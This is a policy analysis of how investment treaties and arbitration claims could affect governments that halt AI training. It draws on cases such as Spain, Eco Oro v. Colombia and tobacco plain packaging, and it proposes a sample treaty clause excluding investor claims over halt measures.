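A state that wins may have trouble collecting as well. ICSID examined 80 awards that covered only legal costs, which a losing investor often owes to the state. The debtor had paid voluntarily in 36 percent of them. In 30 percent, the creditor had not tried to enforce the award, sometimes because enforcement would have cost too much.

### Spain's unpaid awards

Spain is the clearest example of a rich country that does not pay arbitration awards. Its cuts to renewable energy subsidies led to more than 50 claims worth over 10 billion euros in total, according to Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Staunton, the editor of European Business Magazine, counts 27 investors with unpaid awards, who are owed 1.75 billion euros in compensation, or 2.29 billion with interest and legal costs. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Spain tops the ranking as the most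 non compliant state* (2025) describes a report that found that the number of unpaid awards worldwide and the amount owed had both risen since the year before.

Spain relies mainly on the Achmea ruling against arbitration between EU investors and EU states. In March 2025 the European Commission also decided that paying one of the awards against Spain would be unlawful state aid. Charles Russell Speechlys finds that Spain has largely succeeded in blocking enforcement inside the EU, while courts in Switzerland, Australia, Britain and the United States have upheld awards against it.

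The creditors have therefore looked for Spanish money elsewhere. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than 469 million euros under four awards. In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington allowed two European investors to begin seizing Spanish assets to collect an award worth more than 156 million dollars, according to Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says* (2026). Before the football World Cup, creditors searched for American companies that owed money to Spain's sports bodies. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) reports that they are also pursuing the fees airlines pay to cross Spanish airspace.

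Spain did pay one investor, the Japanese company JGC, 32 million euros in June 2025, as Chambers notes. Spain could not use its main argument against JGC because the company comes from outside the EU. A government that halted AI training would also lack that argument against an American or Korean investor. It could still refuse to pay, but interest would keep growing, and its commercial property abroad would be at risk of seizure for as long as the creditors kept looking for it.

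## How the threat of a claim affects governments, and whether to compensate

A government that loses a case can refuse to pay, as Spain has done, but fear of losing may still keep it from issuing an order. Officials may also delay or weaken a measure because they fear a claim, even one they would probably win. This is called regulatory chill. Winning is also expensive, because a state spends about 5 million dollars on average to defend itself, according to *Paying polluters* (Boyd, 2023), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and the environment.

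### Delay, dilution and no effect

*Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) describes several ways that fear of a claim can influence a ministry. Officials may avoid measures that could lead to a claim, even before anyone has complained, or they may back down after a particular investor threatens them. They may also wait because an investor has sued another country over a similar rule, which Tienhaara calls cross-border chill. An investor can profit from this delay even if it expects to lose the case, because it keeps selling in other countries while they wait.

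To show that fear of a claim delayed a measure, a researcher would need a timetable from before the threat and some record that officials postponed it because of the threat. The evidence is stronger if the government adopts the measure soon after the threat disappears.

Comparing drafts reveals dilution if a strict version was weakened after legal advice about a possible claim. A government could dilute a training halt simply by raising the computing threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and outsiders might see only the final number.

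A threat had no effect if the government took it seriously and still adopted the same measure on schedule. The absence of a known retreat doesn't prove this, because officials rarely admit to retreating and there is no record of a rule that everyone was afraid to draft.

### Plain packaging in other countries

The best evidence that claims delay regulation comes from tobacco. Philip Morris gave Australia notice of its claim over plain packaging in June 2011. In 2013 New Zealand's government said it would pursue a similar law but would have to manage the legal risks, and it pointed to the challenges in Australia. Australia won in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law nine months later. New Zealand did not wait for the World Trade Organization to rule on other countries' complaints about the Australian law, so the investment claim probably contributed to the delay.

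Not every government was as cautious as New Zealand. Britain, which has many investment treaties, approved plain packaging in March 2015, while Philip Morris's cases against Australia and Uruguay were still open. But New Zealand's caution does seem to have been part of a pattern. *Information and risk*, a dissertation on how investor disputes affect the spread of policies, used monthly data on 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. It found that anti-smoking policies under international challenge spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged ones while those challenges were pending.

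Canada's experience in the 1990s is harder to interpret. The government considered plain packaging for tobacco, and many people believe the threat of a NAFTA claim deterred it. But IISD thinks the debate finally ended because the Supreme Court invalidated the country's main tobacco law in 1995.

Claims do not always deter other governments from regulating. The chemical company Dow challenged Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide while other Canadian provinces and cities were considering similar bans. Dow asked for only 2 million Canadian dollars, less than such a case usually costs, so several observers suspected that its main aim was to deter the others. Dow settled, and Tienhaara sees no sign that the case held back pesticide rules in Canada.

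### Weaker measures after a threat

Boyd gives several examples of dilution. New Zealand banned new offshore oil exploration in 2018 but left existing permits alone. Denmark set a 2050 end date for oil and gas production, which affected only one licence. France announced a plan to end fossil fuel extraction by 2040, then adopted weaker rules after Vermilion, a Canadian company and France's largest oil producer, threatened a claim. Indonesia let 13 companies keep mining in protected forests after foreign mining companies made similar threats.

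These examples vary in strength. New Zealand's is one of the stronger ones, because its former climate minister has acknowledged that fear of claims was part of the reason (Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher 2025, *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*). Denmark feared having to pay "incredibly expensive" compensation for an earlier date, but its own constitution can also require compensation, as the telecoms company TDC NET's case showed. In France, Vermilion was important enough that it could have lobbied successfully without a treaty.

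According to IISD (2026), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, found that investment agreements *may* lead to regulatory chill, and a judge of the International Court of Justice cited the finding in those terms. Boyd overstates it by saying the panel has "confirmed" that the threat of claims holds back climate action.

### Keystone XL and Uber

In 2015 President Obama's administration refused a permit for Keystone XL, a pipeline that would have carried crude oil from Alberta to American refineries. The Canadian company behind it, now called TC Energy, claimed 15 billion dollars under NAFTA the next year. President Trump then approved the pipeline, and the company dropped its claim. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, which campaigns against investor-state arbitration, reports that Trump made dropping the claim a condition of approval. Tienhaara,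 who generally takes regulatory chill seriously, thinks the claim is unlikely to have influenced him.

President Biden cancelled the permit in January 2021, although the company had already shown that it was willing to sue. It brought a second claim, again for 15 billion dollars, under the three-year extension of NAFTA's arbitration rules that Windstream also used. In July 2024 a majority of the tribunal dismissed the case because the extension covered only measures taken before NAFTA ended in July 2020. A claim of this size had no visible effect on American policy, but the United States had never lost a NAFTA case and could have afforded to lose this one.

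The timing of Uber's dispute with Colombia suggests a successful threat more strongly, but doesn't prove one. An appeals court revoked the order against Uber's ride-hailing service a few months after the company gave notice. The competition regulator had issued that order in a taxi company's suit for unfair competition, and the judges could have reversed it on Colombian law alone. Crediting the notice would require evidence that it reached the judges, such as a government submission in the appeal that mentioned the treaty.

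Disputes like Uber's are probably common. Lightfoot and colleagues observe that technology companies and states settle most of their disputes by negotiation, often while legal proceedings are under way or threatened. If a government quietly raised a computing threshold during such talks, no database of claims would record it.

### What the broader studies found

Case studies can't show how common regulatory chill is, because researchers tend to choose cases in which a government backed down. Berge and Berger (2019), in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, combined data on 855 claims against 112 countries with records of those countries' environmental rules from 1990 to 2017. They found no overall chilling effect from either pending claims or claims the state had lost.

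The average hid differences by bureaucratic capacity. States with capable bureaucracies passed fewer environmental rules as pending claims accumulated, perhaps because their lawyers vet new proposals more carefully. States with weak bureaucracies passed more, which surprised the researchers. The published version, *Do investor-state dispute settlement cases influence domestic environmental regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), looked at claims over environmental measures and again found the stronger negative link in high-capacity states. Berge and Berger also suggest that some chill may be sound risk management.

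This is the best evidence against a general chill, but it measures only how a state behaves after being sued itself. It doesn't capture the effect of threats that never become claims, or of another country's case on governments watching it, as New Zealand's did. A weakened law may also count as a new law in such data.

Interviews in Canada also gave mixed results. Côté, in *Is It Chilly Out There?*, found only weak support for the idea that treaties hold regulators back. Van Harten and Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials and mostly in Ontario, the province that lost to Windstream. They concluded in *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (2017) that possible claims do put pressure on decisions, partly because they endanger officials' careers, but that strong political commitment can overcome that pressure. Both findings may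 be right, since a regulator may never have heard of investment arbitration even though a government lawyer checks every proposal for the risk of a claim.

Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, instead tracked what happened to rules after investors challenged them. They identified 371 claims filed between 1987 and 2017 that disputed a specific rule. By 2018, states had changed the rule in the claimant's favour in 88 of these cases (24 percent), including 20 in which the state had won the arbitration. The rule stayed in place in 167 cases, and they could not establish what happened in the other 116.

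The 24 percent does not measure chill, because the rules most often ended by expiring, and a single Argentine emergency law, which lapsed in 2018, had led to 32 of the claims. Moehlecke and colleagues themselves think states often give way because the claimant matters to local supply chains. If they are right, a cloud company that runs a country's hospital records could have leverage over a training halt even where no treaty applied.

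These studies provide better evidence that the threat of claims delays regulation in particular fields than that it causes a general retreat from regulation. AI resembles tobacco in some relevant ways, since a few companies operate in many countries and governments can easily copy one another's rules. Tienhaara adds that tobacco companies had little public goodwill to lose by suing. AI developers with millions of customers have more to lose, although the investment funds that own data centres may not.

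Delay would also do more damage with AI than with tobacco. Philip Morris's case against Australia lasted four and a half years, and a large AI training run takes months. A government that waited for the first arbitration over a halt to finish would in effect have decided not to order one. States that ordered halts on the same day under an international agreement would have no earlier case to wait for, but fear of claims could still keep some from joining.

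### The burden on a small host state

Developing countries have more reason than advanced economies to fear claims. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026), economists at France's central bank, found in *Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms* that emerging and developing economies faced about 80 percent of claims between 1987 and 2023. Tribunals ruled for them in 41 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for advanced economies. When they lost, they owed 285 million dollars on average, excluding a 40 billion dollar award against Russia, compared with 113 million for advanced economies. These gaps don't necessarily mean that tribunals are biased, since the two groups may have treated investors differently.

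Poorer states also tend to have older treaties and fewer specialist lawyers, as Boyd points out. Uruguay has acknowledged that it could not have defended its tobacco rules without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg. Pakistan owed 5.8 billion dollars, including interest, for refusing Tethyan's copper and gold mine. That was more than it received in grants and loans after its 2022 floods. Pakistan eventually let the mine go ahead.

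Suppose a tribunal awarded the owner of one data centre 3.97 billion dollars, the loss assumed for a permanent training halt in the earlier valuation example. That is little more than a hundredth of one percent of a year's economic output for the United States, but 5 percent for a country with an economy the size of Uruguay's, about 80 billion dollars. China could absorb the sum almost as easily as the United States. The governments with most of the computing power are therefore the ones that could best afford a halt, but a small country could still undermine an international halt by keeping its single foreign-owned cluster running. It would make sense for the larger states to promise such a country help with its legal costs, and perhaps with an award, before it signed the agreement to halt.

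### The case for paying

Whether a government should pay compensation is a separate question from whether a treaty obliges it to. Treaties protect only some foreign owners, but a government could choose to compensate everyone whose chips it had idled, or no one.

Investors argue that they should not have to pay for everyone's safety. This argument is strongest where the state invited the investment, for instance if a ministry offered tax breaks and a grid connection for a training cluster and then banned training a year later. It is weaker if the government warned from the start that it might order a halt.

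Payment could also encourage owners to cooperate. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used, and an owner facing a total loss would have a strong reason to hide them, ship them abroad or fight the order in court. A government could pay in instalments, each after a successful inspection. It could also require the owner to drop its lawsuits, as Germany did when it paid its nuclear operators.

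Some economists and lawyers would add that a government which has to pay compensation will think harder before it acts, and might find that licensing or inspections would achieve the same goal for less money. In the economic model in *Regulatory chill and the effect of investor state dispute settlements* (2016), changing compensation and investors' rights together can, under some conditions, leave both sides better off than they would be in a national court. But in the same model, weak lawsuits may deter regulation that would benefit the host country. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit the whole world, but only one government would pay the compensation. If it had to pay in full, it might therefore act too late.

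### The case against paying

Boyd objects to compensating fossil fuel companies for having to stop an activity that harms others. Under environmental law the polluter usually pays, and Boyd thinks arbitration has reversed this principle. The objection applies only partly to AI, because a coal plant has already done damage, whereas an AI developer may have harmed nobody before the halt, and much of its equipment can safely do other work. Still, any money the government pays for idle chips is money it cannot spend on safety research or hospitals.

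A promise of compensation would also encourage companies to build quickly before a halt. Suppose a cluster costs 1 billion dollars and would bring in 1.5 billion if training continued, but nothing after a halt. If the chance of a halt is 40 percent, the expected income is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 billion, which is less than the cost, so a sensible company would not build. If the government promised to refund the cost after a halt, the expected income would rise by 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 billion, to 1.3 billion. The company would then build, and taxpayers would carry the risk that had deterred it. More chips would also be in place when a halt came, making it more expensive and harder to enforce.

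A cut-off date largely solves this problem. The government could refund only what owners had spent before it announced that a halt was possible, less whatever the chips could still earn or be sold for. Germany's constitutional court set a similar cut-off when it protected only nuclear investments made before the ministry gave notice of its moratorium. An announcement with a later deadline might start a rush to spend, so the cut-off should be the day of the announcement.

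The developers' own warnings of extinction are another reason not to pay them. They kept buying chips after the 2023 statement, so they can hardly claim that a halt surprised them, and their investors could read the same warnings. But if a government reduced a company's compensation because of its published warnings, it would discourage other companies from publishing theirs. The government would do better to apply the same cut-off date to every company, including those that never mentioned any danger.

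## Wording a clause that excludes claims over a halt

States that agree to halt AI training could agree in the same text that investors may not take them to arbitration over the halt. How well this exclusion works depends on its wording. When Colombia restricted mining in a fragile ecosystem, it relied on an environmental exception in its trade agreement with Canada, but a tribunal still held it liable to a Canadian company.

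### What draft halt agreements say about investors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. None of its fifteen articles mentions investment treaties, investors' claims or a duty to compensate owners, and only states can use its dispute procedure.

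Compensation comes up only in the accompanying notes. According to one note, the United States could bring chips under central control by taking them under the Fifth Amendment and paying for them. An appendix suggests that governments buy chips outright, or offer benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites.

The gap matters because the draft would require governments to do much more than stop training. They would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A state that broke the agreement might have to give up AI hardware, and a state that withdrew would have to send its clusters abroad or disable them permanently. Any of these orders would give a foreign owner a stronger expropriation claim than a halt on training alone would.

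The omission may come from the treaties the draft imitates, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows principles from these two treaties. Governments own nuclear warheads, so nobody had to ask whether a foreign shareholder could claim compensation for a dismantled one. That question does arise for AI chips, because private companies own most of them.

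### Four things a clause can remove

A clause can remove the investment from the treaty's protection. The Energy Charter Treaty now does this for some fossil fuels. It protects investments connected with an "Economic Activity in the Energy Sector", so an oil field loses protection if oil production no longer counts as such an activity. The Energy Charter Conference's *Modifications and Changes to Annexes to the Energy Charter Treaty* (2024) made that change for new investments in the EU and Britain from September 3, 2025. For existing investments in the EU, protection ends ten years after the relevant section enters into force, and by the end of 2040 at the latest. (Britain and the EU itself had left the treaty before September 2025, so the change mainly affects member states that stayed.)

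The exclusion is easy to apply because it identifies fuels by their customs codes, but it needed many exceptions. New gas-fired power plants in the EU, for example, keep their protection until the end of 2030 if they emit less than 380 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and can also use cleaner gases. Each state also chose whether to exclude fossil fuels. IISD's *Newly Released Text for Modernized Energy Charter Treaty* criticised the result because at least 20 members would keep protecting fossil fuel investments indefinitely. Governments that want to copy the model for AI can't present it as a general precedent, because the members recorded that it was "an exceptional measure" and no basis for other agreements.

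This approach works poorly for AI. A clause that excluded large clusters would also remove protection from the lawful business of running existing models. If a government later seized a data centre to give it to a local company, the foreign owner would have no treaty claim.

A second type of clause leaves the investment protected but removes a class of measures from the treaty's obligations. Security exceptions usually work this way, and so do many clauses on tax. But a tribunal normally decides whether a measure belongs to the class. The Energy Charter Treaty excludes most tax measures, but in the Yukos cases (2014) the tribunal held that the exclusion covered only genuine taxation. It ordered Russia to pay more than 50 billion dollars for destroying an oil company through tax demands. That result was attractive given Russia's conduct, but a government that had ordered a training halt in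 good faith would also have to defend its motives before it could rely on such a clause.

The tobacco clause in the Trans-Pacific Partnership removes only the investor's right to arbitrate. Negotiators agreed on it in 2015, while Philip Morris's claim against Australia was pending. Under Article 29.5, a state "may elect to deny the benefits" of investor arbitration for claims against a tobacco control measure. It can do so even after an investor has filed, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The United States withdrew in 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the clause in the successor agreement.

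Because the state must choose to use the clause, an investor can still press it not to, perhaps by warning a minister that denying arbitration would frighten away other investors. An automatic bar avoids this pressure. That would matter most to a small country with one large foreign data centre. *Carving-out climate action from investor–State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (Paine and Sheargold, 2024) proposes automatic wording for climate policy. The clause begins "No claim may be brought" and covers measures "related to reducing or stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions". The host state's promises to investors stay in force, so the investor's home state could still bring a case against it.

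Finally, a clause can remove only the duty to compensate. In one narrow example, the EU's agreement with Canada frees a state from compensating an investor when a competent authority orders the state to end or reclaim a subsidy. Such a clause lowers the possible award, but the state must still spend years defending the case.

If South Korea halted training at an American company's data centre near Seoul, the company's legal position would depend on which of the four types of clause applied.

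| What the clause removes | Existing or proposed model | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The investment | Energy Charter exclusion of fossil fuels | Nothing under the treaty, even if the government later seized the site for another reason |
| The measure | Tax carve-outs | Argue before a tribunal that the order was not a genuine halt |
| The claim | Trans-Pacific tobacco clause, climate proposal | Sue in Korean courts, or ask the US government to bring a case |
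| The duty to compensate | EU–Canada clause on subsidies | Arbitrate the whole case and seek a ruling that Korea broke the treaty |

Removing the claim seems the best fit for a training halt, because it spares the government an arbitration over the halt but still protects the data centre against unrelated mistreatment.

### Why Colombia's exception did not work

Many treaties instead contain a general exception, under which nothing in the agreement prevents a state from taking measures necessary to protect life, health or the environment. Eco Oro v. Colombia suggests that this exception protects a state less than it appears to, even when the state orders a halt to prevent a catastrophe.

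Eco Oro, a Canadian company, signed a contract in 2007 to develop a gold and silver deposit in Santurbán. More than half of the area overlapped with a páramo, a high-mountain ecosystem that absorbs and releases water. Colombia banned mining in such ecosystems in 2010 but later made exceptions for some existing projects. In February 2016 its Constitutional Court struck down those exceptions. Eco Oro filed for arbitration that December, and ICSID's *Eco Oro Minerals Corp. v. Republic of Colombia, Award on Damages* (2024) puts the company's claim at $696 million.

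Colombia used the exception in two ways, as IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021) recounts. It first argued that environmental measures were outside its consent to arbitrate. The tribunal disagreed, reasoning that the exception applied "for the purposes of" the investment chapter and so could not make the whole chapter inapplicable. Canada, the other party to the agreement, also opposed Colombia on this point in its own submission.

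Colombia then argued that the exception at least removed any duty to pay compensation. A majority of the tribunal disagreed, finding that the exception allowed Colombia to adopt the ban but did not rule out compensation. The majority pointed to the agreement's annex on expropriation, which specifies when environmental rules do not count as expropriation. It reasoned that the two governments would have written something similar in the exception if they had wanted to rule out compensation there as well.

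On this second point Canada had supported Colombia, telling the tribunal that a measure covered by the exception would not breach the agreement or require compensation. So the majority rejected a reading that both governments shared. Its decision drew heavy criticism and doesn't bind later tribunals, but states drafting a new agreement would be unwise to rely on the next tribunal deciding differently. They can avoid the problem by stating in the agreement what follows when the exception applies.

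The expropriation claim failed because a majority of the tribunal accepted that Colombia had used its police powers. A different majority found that Colombia had treated the investor unfairly, because it had encouraged the project for years, never finally settled the páramo's boundary, and let its ministries pursue conflicting aims. Ontario lost to Windstream for similar reasons.

In July 2024 the tribunal awarded Eco Oro no damages because, according to Colombia's lawyers, the company had not proved that it would have obtained an environmental licence without the breach (Latham & Watkins, *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Páramos Mining Ban Dispute*, 2024). The tribunal was again divided, and it ordered Colombia to protect the company from certain taxes (Law360, *ICSID Publishes No-Damages Award In Mining Company Claim Against Colombia*, 2024). Eco Oro called the ruling "deeply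 flawed" and said it contradicted the earlier decision (Cambridge International Law Journal, *Eco Oro v Colombia*). A year later the company hired new lawyers and announced that it would try to revive its claim (Simson, *Eco Oro Wants Colombia Mining Damages Claim Revived*, 2025).

After seven and a half years of arbitration, Colombia therefore avoided damages because of a gap in Eco Oro's evidence, not because of the exception. A government that halted training could not expect a similar gap, because an operating data centre already has its permits.

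### A sample clause

The following clause removes claims from arbitration. It assumes a halt agreement under which an expert organisation, here called the Technical Body, makes the finding that triggers a halt.

1. No investor may bring an arbitration claim under a listed treaty over a halt measure. A halt measure is any act by which a Party carries out a trigger finding, including an order to stop training, admit inspectors, or register, move or switch off AI chips.
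2. A trigger finding is a decision by the Technical Body, published with reasons, that an AI capability has reached a level described in Annex A. It lapses after two years unless the Body renews it with new reasons. In an emergency, the Body's director may make a finding alone, which lapses after 30 days unless the Body confirms it.
3. If an investor files a claim, the host state may ask the Technical Body to certify within 60 days that the act is a halt measure. Either the host state or the investor's home state may appeal within 30 days to an independent panel, which decides within 120 days. No tribunal may proceed in the meantime, and the final decision binds it. A claim over a halt measure ends, and the investor may not file it again.
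4. Paragraph 1 does not protect an act to the extent that it favours the host state's own laboratories or companies over foreign ones without a published safety reason.
5. An investor that filed a claim before this clause took effect may continue it, but may not add losses from a later halt measure.
6. If a trigger finding lapses or the Body withdraws it, the host state has 90 days to lift its halt measures. Investors may claim only for losses after that period, unless the host state obtained the finding with evidence it knew to be false.
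7. The host state gives every affected owner a prompt hearing before an independent court. Owners that comply with inspections may apply to a common fund for money they spent before the agreement was announced. The fund's total payments may not exceed the limit in Annex B.
8. This clause does not imply that a halt measure would otherwise breach a treaty, and it leaves the host state's other defences intact.

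### Which measures the clause should cover

A broad clause might bar claims over any measure "related to AI safety". It would need little updating, and few investors could get around it. But a government could use it to shut a foreign cloud company out of its market and call the decision a safety rule. McLaughlin argues that governments may be tempted to protect their own AI companies because developing AI costs a great deal and copying an existing system costs little, so whoever moves first has a large advantage. Home states would hesitate to sign a clause that left their investors exposed to that kind of protectionism.

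A narrow clause might bar only claims over "an order to stop a training run above 10^24 operations". Investors' lawyers would then look for claims that the wording didn't cover. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Three large AI servers in one building would exceed that limit. An owner forced to move its servers could argue that its claim concerned the move or the lost lease, not training.

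The sample clause covers many kinds of act, as does the tobacco clause, whose list includes inspections and record-keeping as well as rules on packaging and sale. To limit abuse, the sample clause requires each act to implement a trigger finding. It would not protect a government that banned foreign data centres with no finding in force.

If the clause covered only measures "necessary" to carry out the trigger finding, investors would argue that a milder measure would have worked. Paine and Sheargold prefer "related to", which trade tribunals have interpreted as a close and genuine relationship between ends and means. That wording suits climate policy, where almost any sector may have to change. A trigger finding is more specific, so a clause can require a closer connection without requiring that the measure be indispensable.

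They also avoid mentioning the Paris Agreement in their definition, because references to other treaties cause disputes and become outdated. A halt clause has to refer to another treaty, but the reference should cause less trouble because a trigger finding would identify what states had to stop. The agreement should extend the clause to findings under any successor agreement.

Some governments will want to go further than the finding requires. If the finding required a halt above 10^24 operations and a country stopped everything above 10^22, the clause would cover only the halt above 10^24. The stricter part would not necessarily be unlawful, but the government would have to defend it with police powers or a security exception. The parties could then litigate which part of the halt the clause covers, much as India's mixed motives led to disputes in the satellite cases. Covering stricter rules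 as well would remove that dispute, but any member could then ban nearly all AI work and still claim the agreement's protection.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would need slightly different wording, because its limits apply from the start, without a trigger finding. The clause could refer to the agreement's thresholds instead. The 30-day emergency finding in the sample follows their text, which lets the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately but requires approval for the change to last beyond 30 days. If approval never came, the clause would still protect a state for what it did during those 30 days. Otherwise governments would have a reason to wait for approval when speed mattered.

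### Who decides that a measure qualifies

The simplest solution would be to let the host state decide whether the clause applies, as KORUS does for essential security, but this is also the easiest arrangement to abuse. If the investment tribunal decided instead, the state would have to go through arbitration to show that the claim is excluded from it. IISD's *Investor–State Dispute Settlement and Fossil Fuels* notes that past tax carve-outs have often failed to keep tribunals from taking jurisdiction, and recommends that states end claims covered by a carve-out before a tribunal is formed.

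Paine and Sheargold would first ask the environmental authorities of the host and home states to decide together whether the measure qualifies. If they don't agree within 120 days, either state has ten days to ask for a panel, most of whose members must be experts in climate law or policy. The panel has another 120 days to decide. The arbitration pauses in the meantime, and if the measure qualifies, the investor is treated as having withdrawn its claim. Paine and Sheargold adapted the procedure from clauses on financial regulation in many trade agreements.

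For a training halt, the Technical Body is better placed than two national agencies to say whether an order carries out the Body's own finding, and it would give the same answer in every country. But it has an interest in protecting the halt, so its decision on whether a government favoured local companies should not be final. The sample clause therefore allows an appeal to an independent panel, and at least some of the panel's members should understand AI. The whole process would take up to 210 days, plus the time needed to choose the panel, compared with a total of 250 days under Paine and Sheargold's limits.

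The Body's certificates should also be exempt from any member's veto. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Under that rule, if an American developer brought a claim against South Korea, the United States could block the certificate that would end it.

Only states can appeal under the sample clause, because letting investors appeal would bring back much of the litigation the clause is meant to prevent. But a home state that strongly supports the halt may refuse to appeal even when its investor has a fair complaint about discrimination, and the investor would then depend on the host state's courts.

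### Claims already filed, and halts that last too long

Some governments may halt training on their own before an agreement exists, so investors could already have filed claims when the clause takes effect. A tribunal might ignore a clause that ended those claims, because the ICSID Convention does not let a state withdraw its consent to arbitrate once the investor has also consented. According to Steptoe's *Energy Charter Treaty 2.0*, the Energy Charter's new exclusions do not apply to disputes that investors submitted before September 3, 2025.

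The sample clause takes the same approach but stops investors from adding later losses to an existing claim. Suppose a government halted training in January and a trigger finding followed in October. An investor that had sued in June could still claim for losses from the first nine months, but not for losses after October, when the government would have had to halt training anyway.

A trigger finding may turn out to be wrong, for example because the test behind it was faulty or the dangerous capability has a simple remedy. The clause still bars claims for the period before the Body withdrew the finding, because a government should not have to pay for following published expert advice. If the bar disappeared retroactively, every government would have to judge the science for itself before acting, and the most cautious finance ministry might decide whether a halt went ahead. The clause makes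 an exception for false evidence because a state could otherwise help create a finding to close a foreign competitor.

Once the finding ends, the government must lift the halt within 90 days or lose its protection. Any award would then be much smaller than one for the whole halt. In the earlier valuation example, the data centre lost 0.8 billion dollars a year. If its government kept the halt for a year after the finding lapsed, the owner could claim for about nine months, or roughly 0.6 billion dollars before interest. The government could still argue that it had good reasons of its own to continue.

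The two-year limit on findings addresses halts with no end date. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe, with no deadline for deciding again. Combined with a ban on claims, such an order could leave owners in Windstream's position without its remedy. Under the sample clause, the Body must publish new reasons every two years or the protection from claims ends. Some governments will object that a deadlocked Body could let a justified finding lapse. They could require only a small majority for renewal, though that would make it easier to renew a finding out of habit.

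### Equal treatment, courts and a capped fund

Paragraph 4 is the main protection against protectionism. If a government stopped a foreign developer's training but let its national champion finish a similar run, the foreign developer could still bring an arbitration claim over the difference in treatment. The government may have a good reason for an exemption, such as safety research that requires a large model, but it has to publish that reason. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Each of these categories could cover several competing companies, so the Technical Body should record who applied for an exemption and its reasons for any refusals.

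The host state's courts deal with simpler mistakes, such as inspectors misjudging the size of a training run or confusing an owner's cluster with a neighbour's. A judge can correct these in weeks, whereas an arbitration takes years. This safeguard depends on the quality of the courts, and investment treaties exist partly because investors don't always trust them. States in the agreement could let owners choose a court in another member state if the host state's judges were not independent, though few governments would accept this easily.

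The fund gives owners something in exchange for the right they lose. The arguments for and against compensating them are the same as for any national scheme, but a common fund can also cap total payments in advance. If the cap were 8 billion dollars and eligible owners had spent 20 billion, each would receive 40 cents for every dollar spent. Governments would know the maximum cost before they signed, which separate arbitrations cannot offer. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, already pay for the regular budget. Those states could also finance the fund, which would spare poorer members the cost.

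A capped fund can't replace owners' rights under national constitutions. The agreement should at least require owners who sue in national courts to subtract whatever the fund paid them from their claims, so that nobody collects twice for the same chips.

The last paragraph addresses a general objection to carve-outs. Excluding claims over training halts might imply that a halt would otherwise break the treaty, and investors could use this against a state whose older treaties had no such clause. Paine and Sheargold reply that carve-outs for tax and financial regulation have not had this effect in practice. They still suggest a sentence to rule it out. They cite the Indonesia-Australia agreement, whose carve-outs, including one for public health, do not affect the state's other exceptions and legal arguments.

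## Applying the exclusion to treaties already in force

A clause in a new halt agreement does not by itself alter the about 2,600 investment treaties already in force, and it cannot bind a state that has not joined. If South Korea joined and Switzerland did not, a Swiss owner of a South Korean data centre could still rely on the investment agreement between the two countries.

If 20 states joined, the new agreement could change any treaty between two of them, which covers 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. But each of the 20 could also have treaties with the 173 other members of the United Nations, which makes another 20 × 173 = 3,460 pairs.

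| Members of the halt agreement | Pairs it could cover | Pairs with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 3,460 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 7,150 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,300 |
| 150 | 11,175 | 6,450 |

Pairs of members outnumber pairs of a member and an outsider only once the agreement has 130 members. Most pairs of states have no treaty. Gantz (2024), in *Does the EU's Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise*, counted 2,222 bilateral treaties in force, about one for every eight pairs of UN members. At that average rate, 20 members would have about 23 treaties with one another and 415 with outsiders. The real numbers would depend on which states joined, because some, such as Germany and China, have far more treaties than average.

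### What members can change among themselves

The general rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs successive treaties on the same subject. If two states have joined both treaties, the earlier one applies only where it is compatible with the later one. If one of the states has joined only one treaty, the treaty they share applies. So a halt agreement could override old investment treaties among its members, but not their treaties with non-members.

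Investors would argue that a treaty about AI and a treaty about investment do not concern the same subject. The tribunal in the Achmea arbitration reasoned similarly in 2010, when Slovakia argued that EU law had displaced its investment treaty with the Netherlands. An older treaty may also have its own rule for conflicts, such as Article 16 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which gives priority to whichever provision favours the investor. A halt agreement should therefore list the treaties it changes and state that it prevails over any conflict rules they contain.

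Two states can amend a bilateral treaty whenever they agree, though many newer treaties, including KORUS, require each side to complete its domestic approval procedures first. A treaty with many parties is harder to change because some may stay out of the halt. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the participating states modify the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit this and the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or defeat the treaty's purpose. They must also notify the other parties. An exclusion limited to halt measures should meet these conditions more easily than an agreement to drop investor protection altogether.

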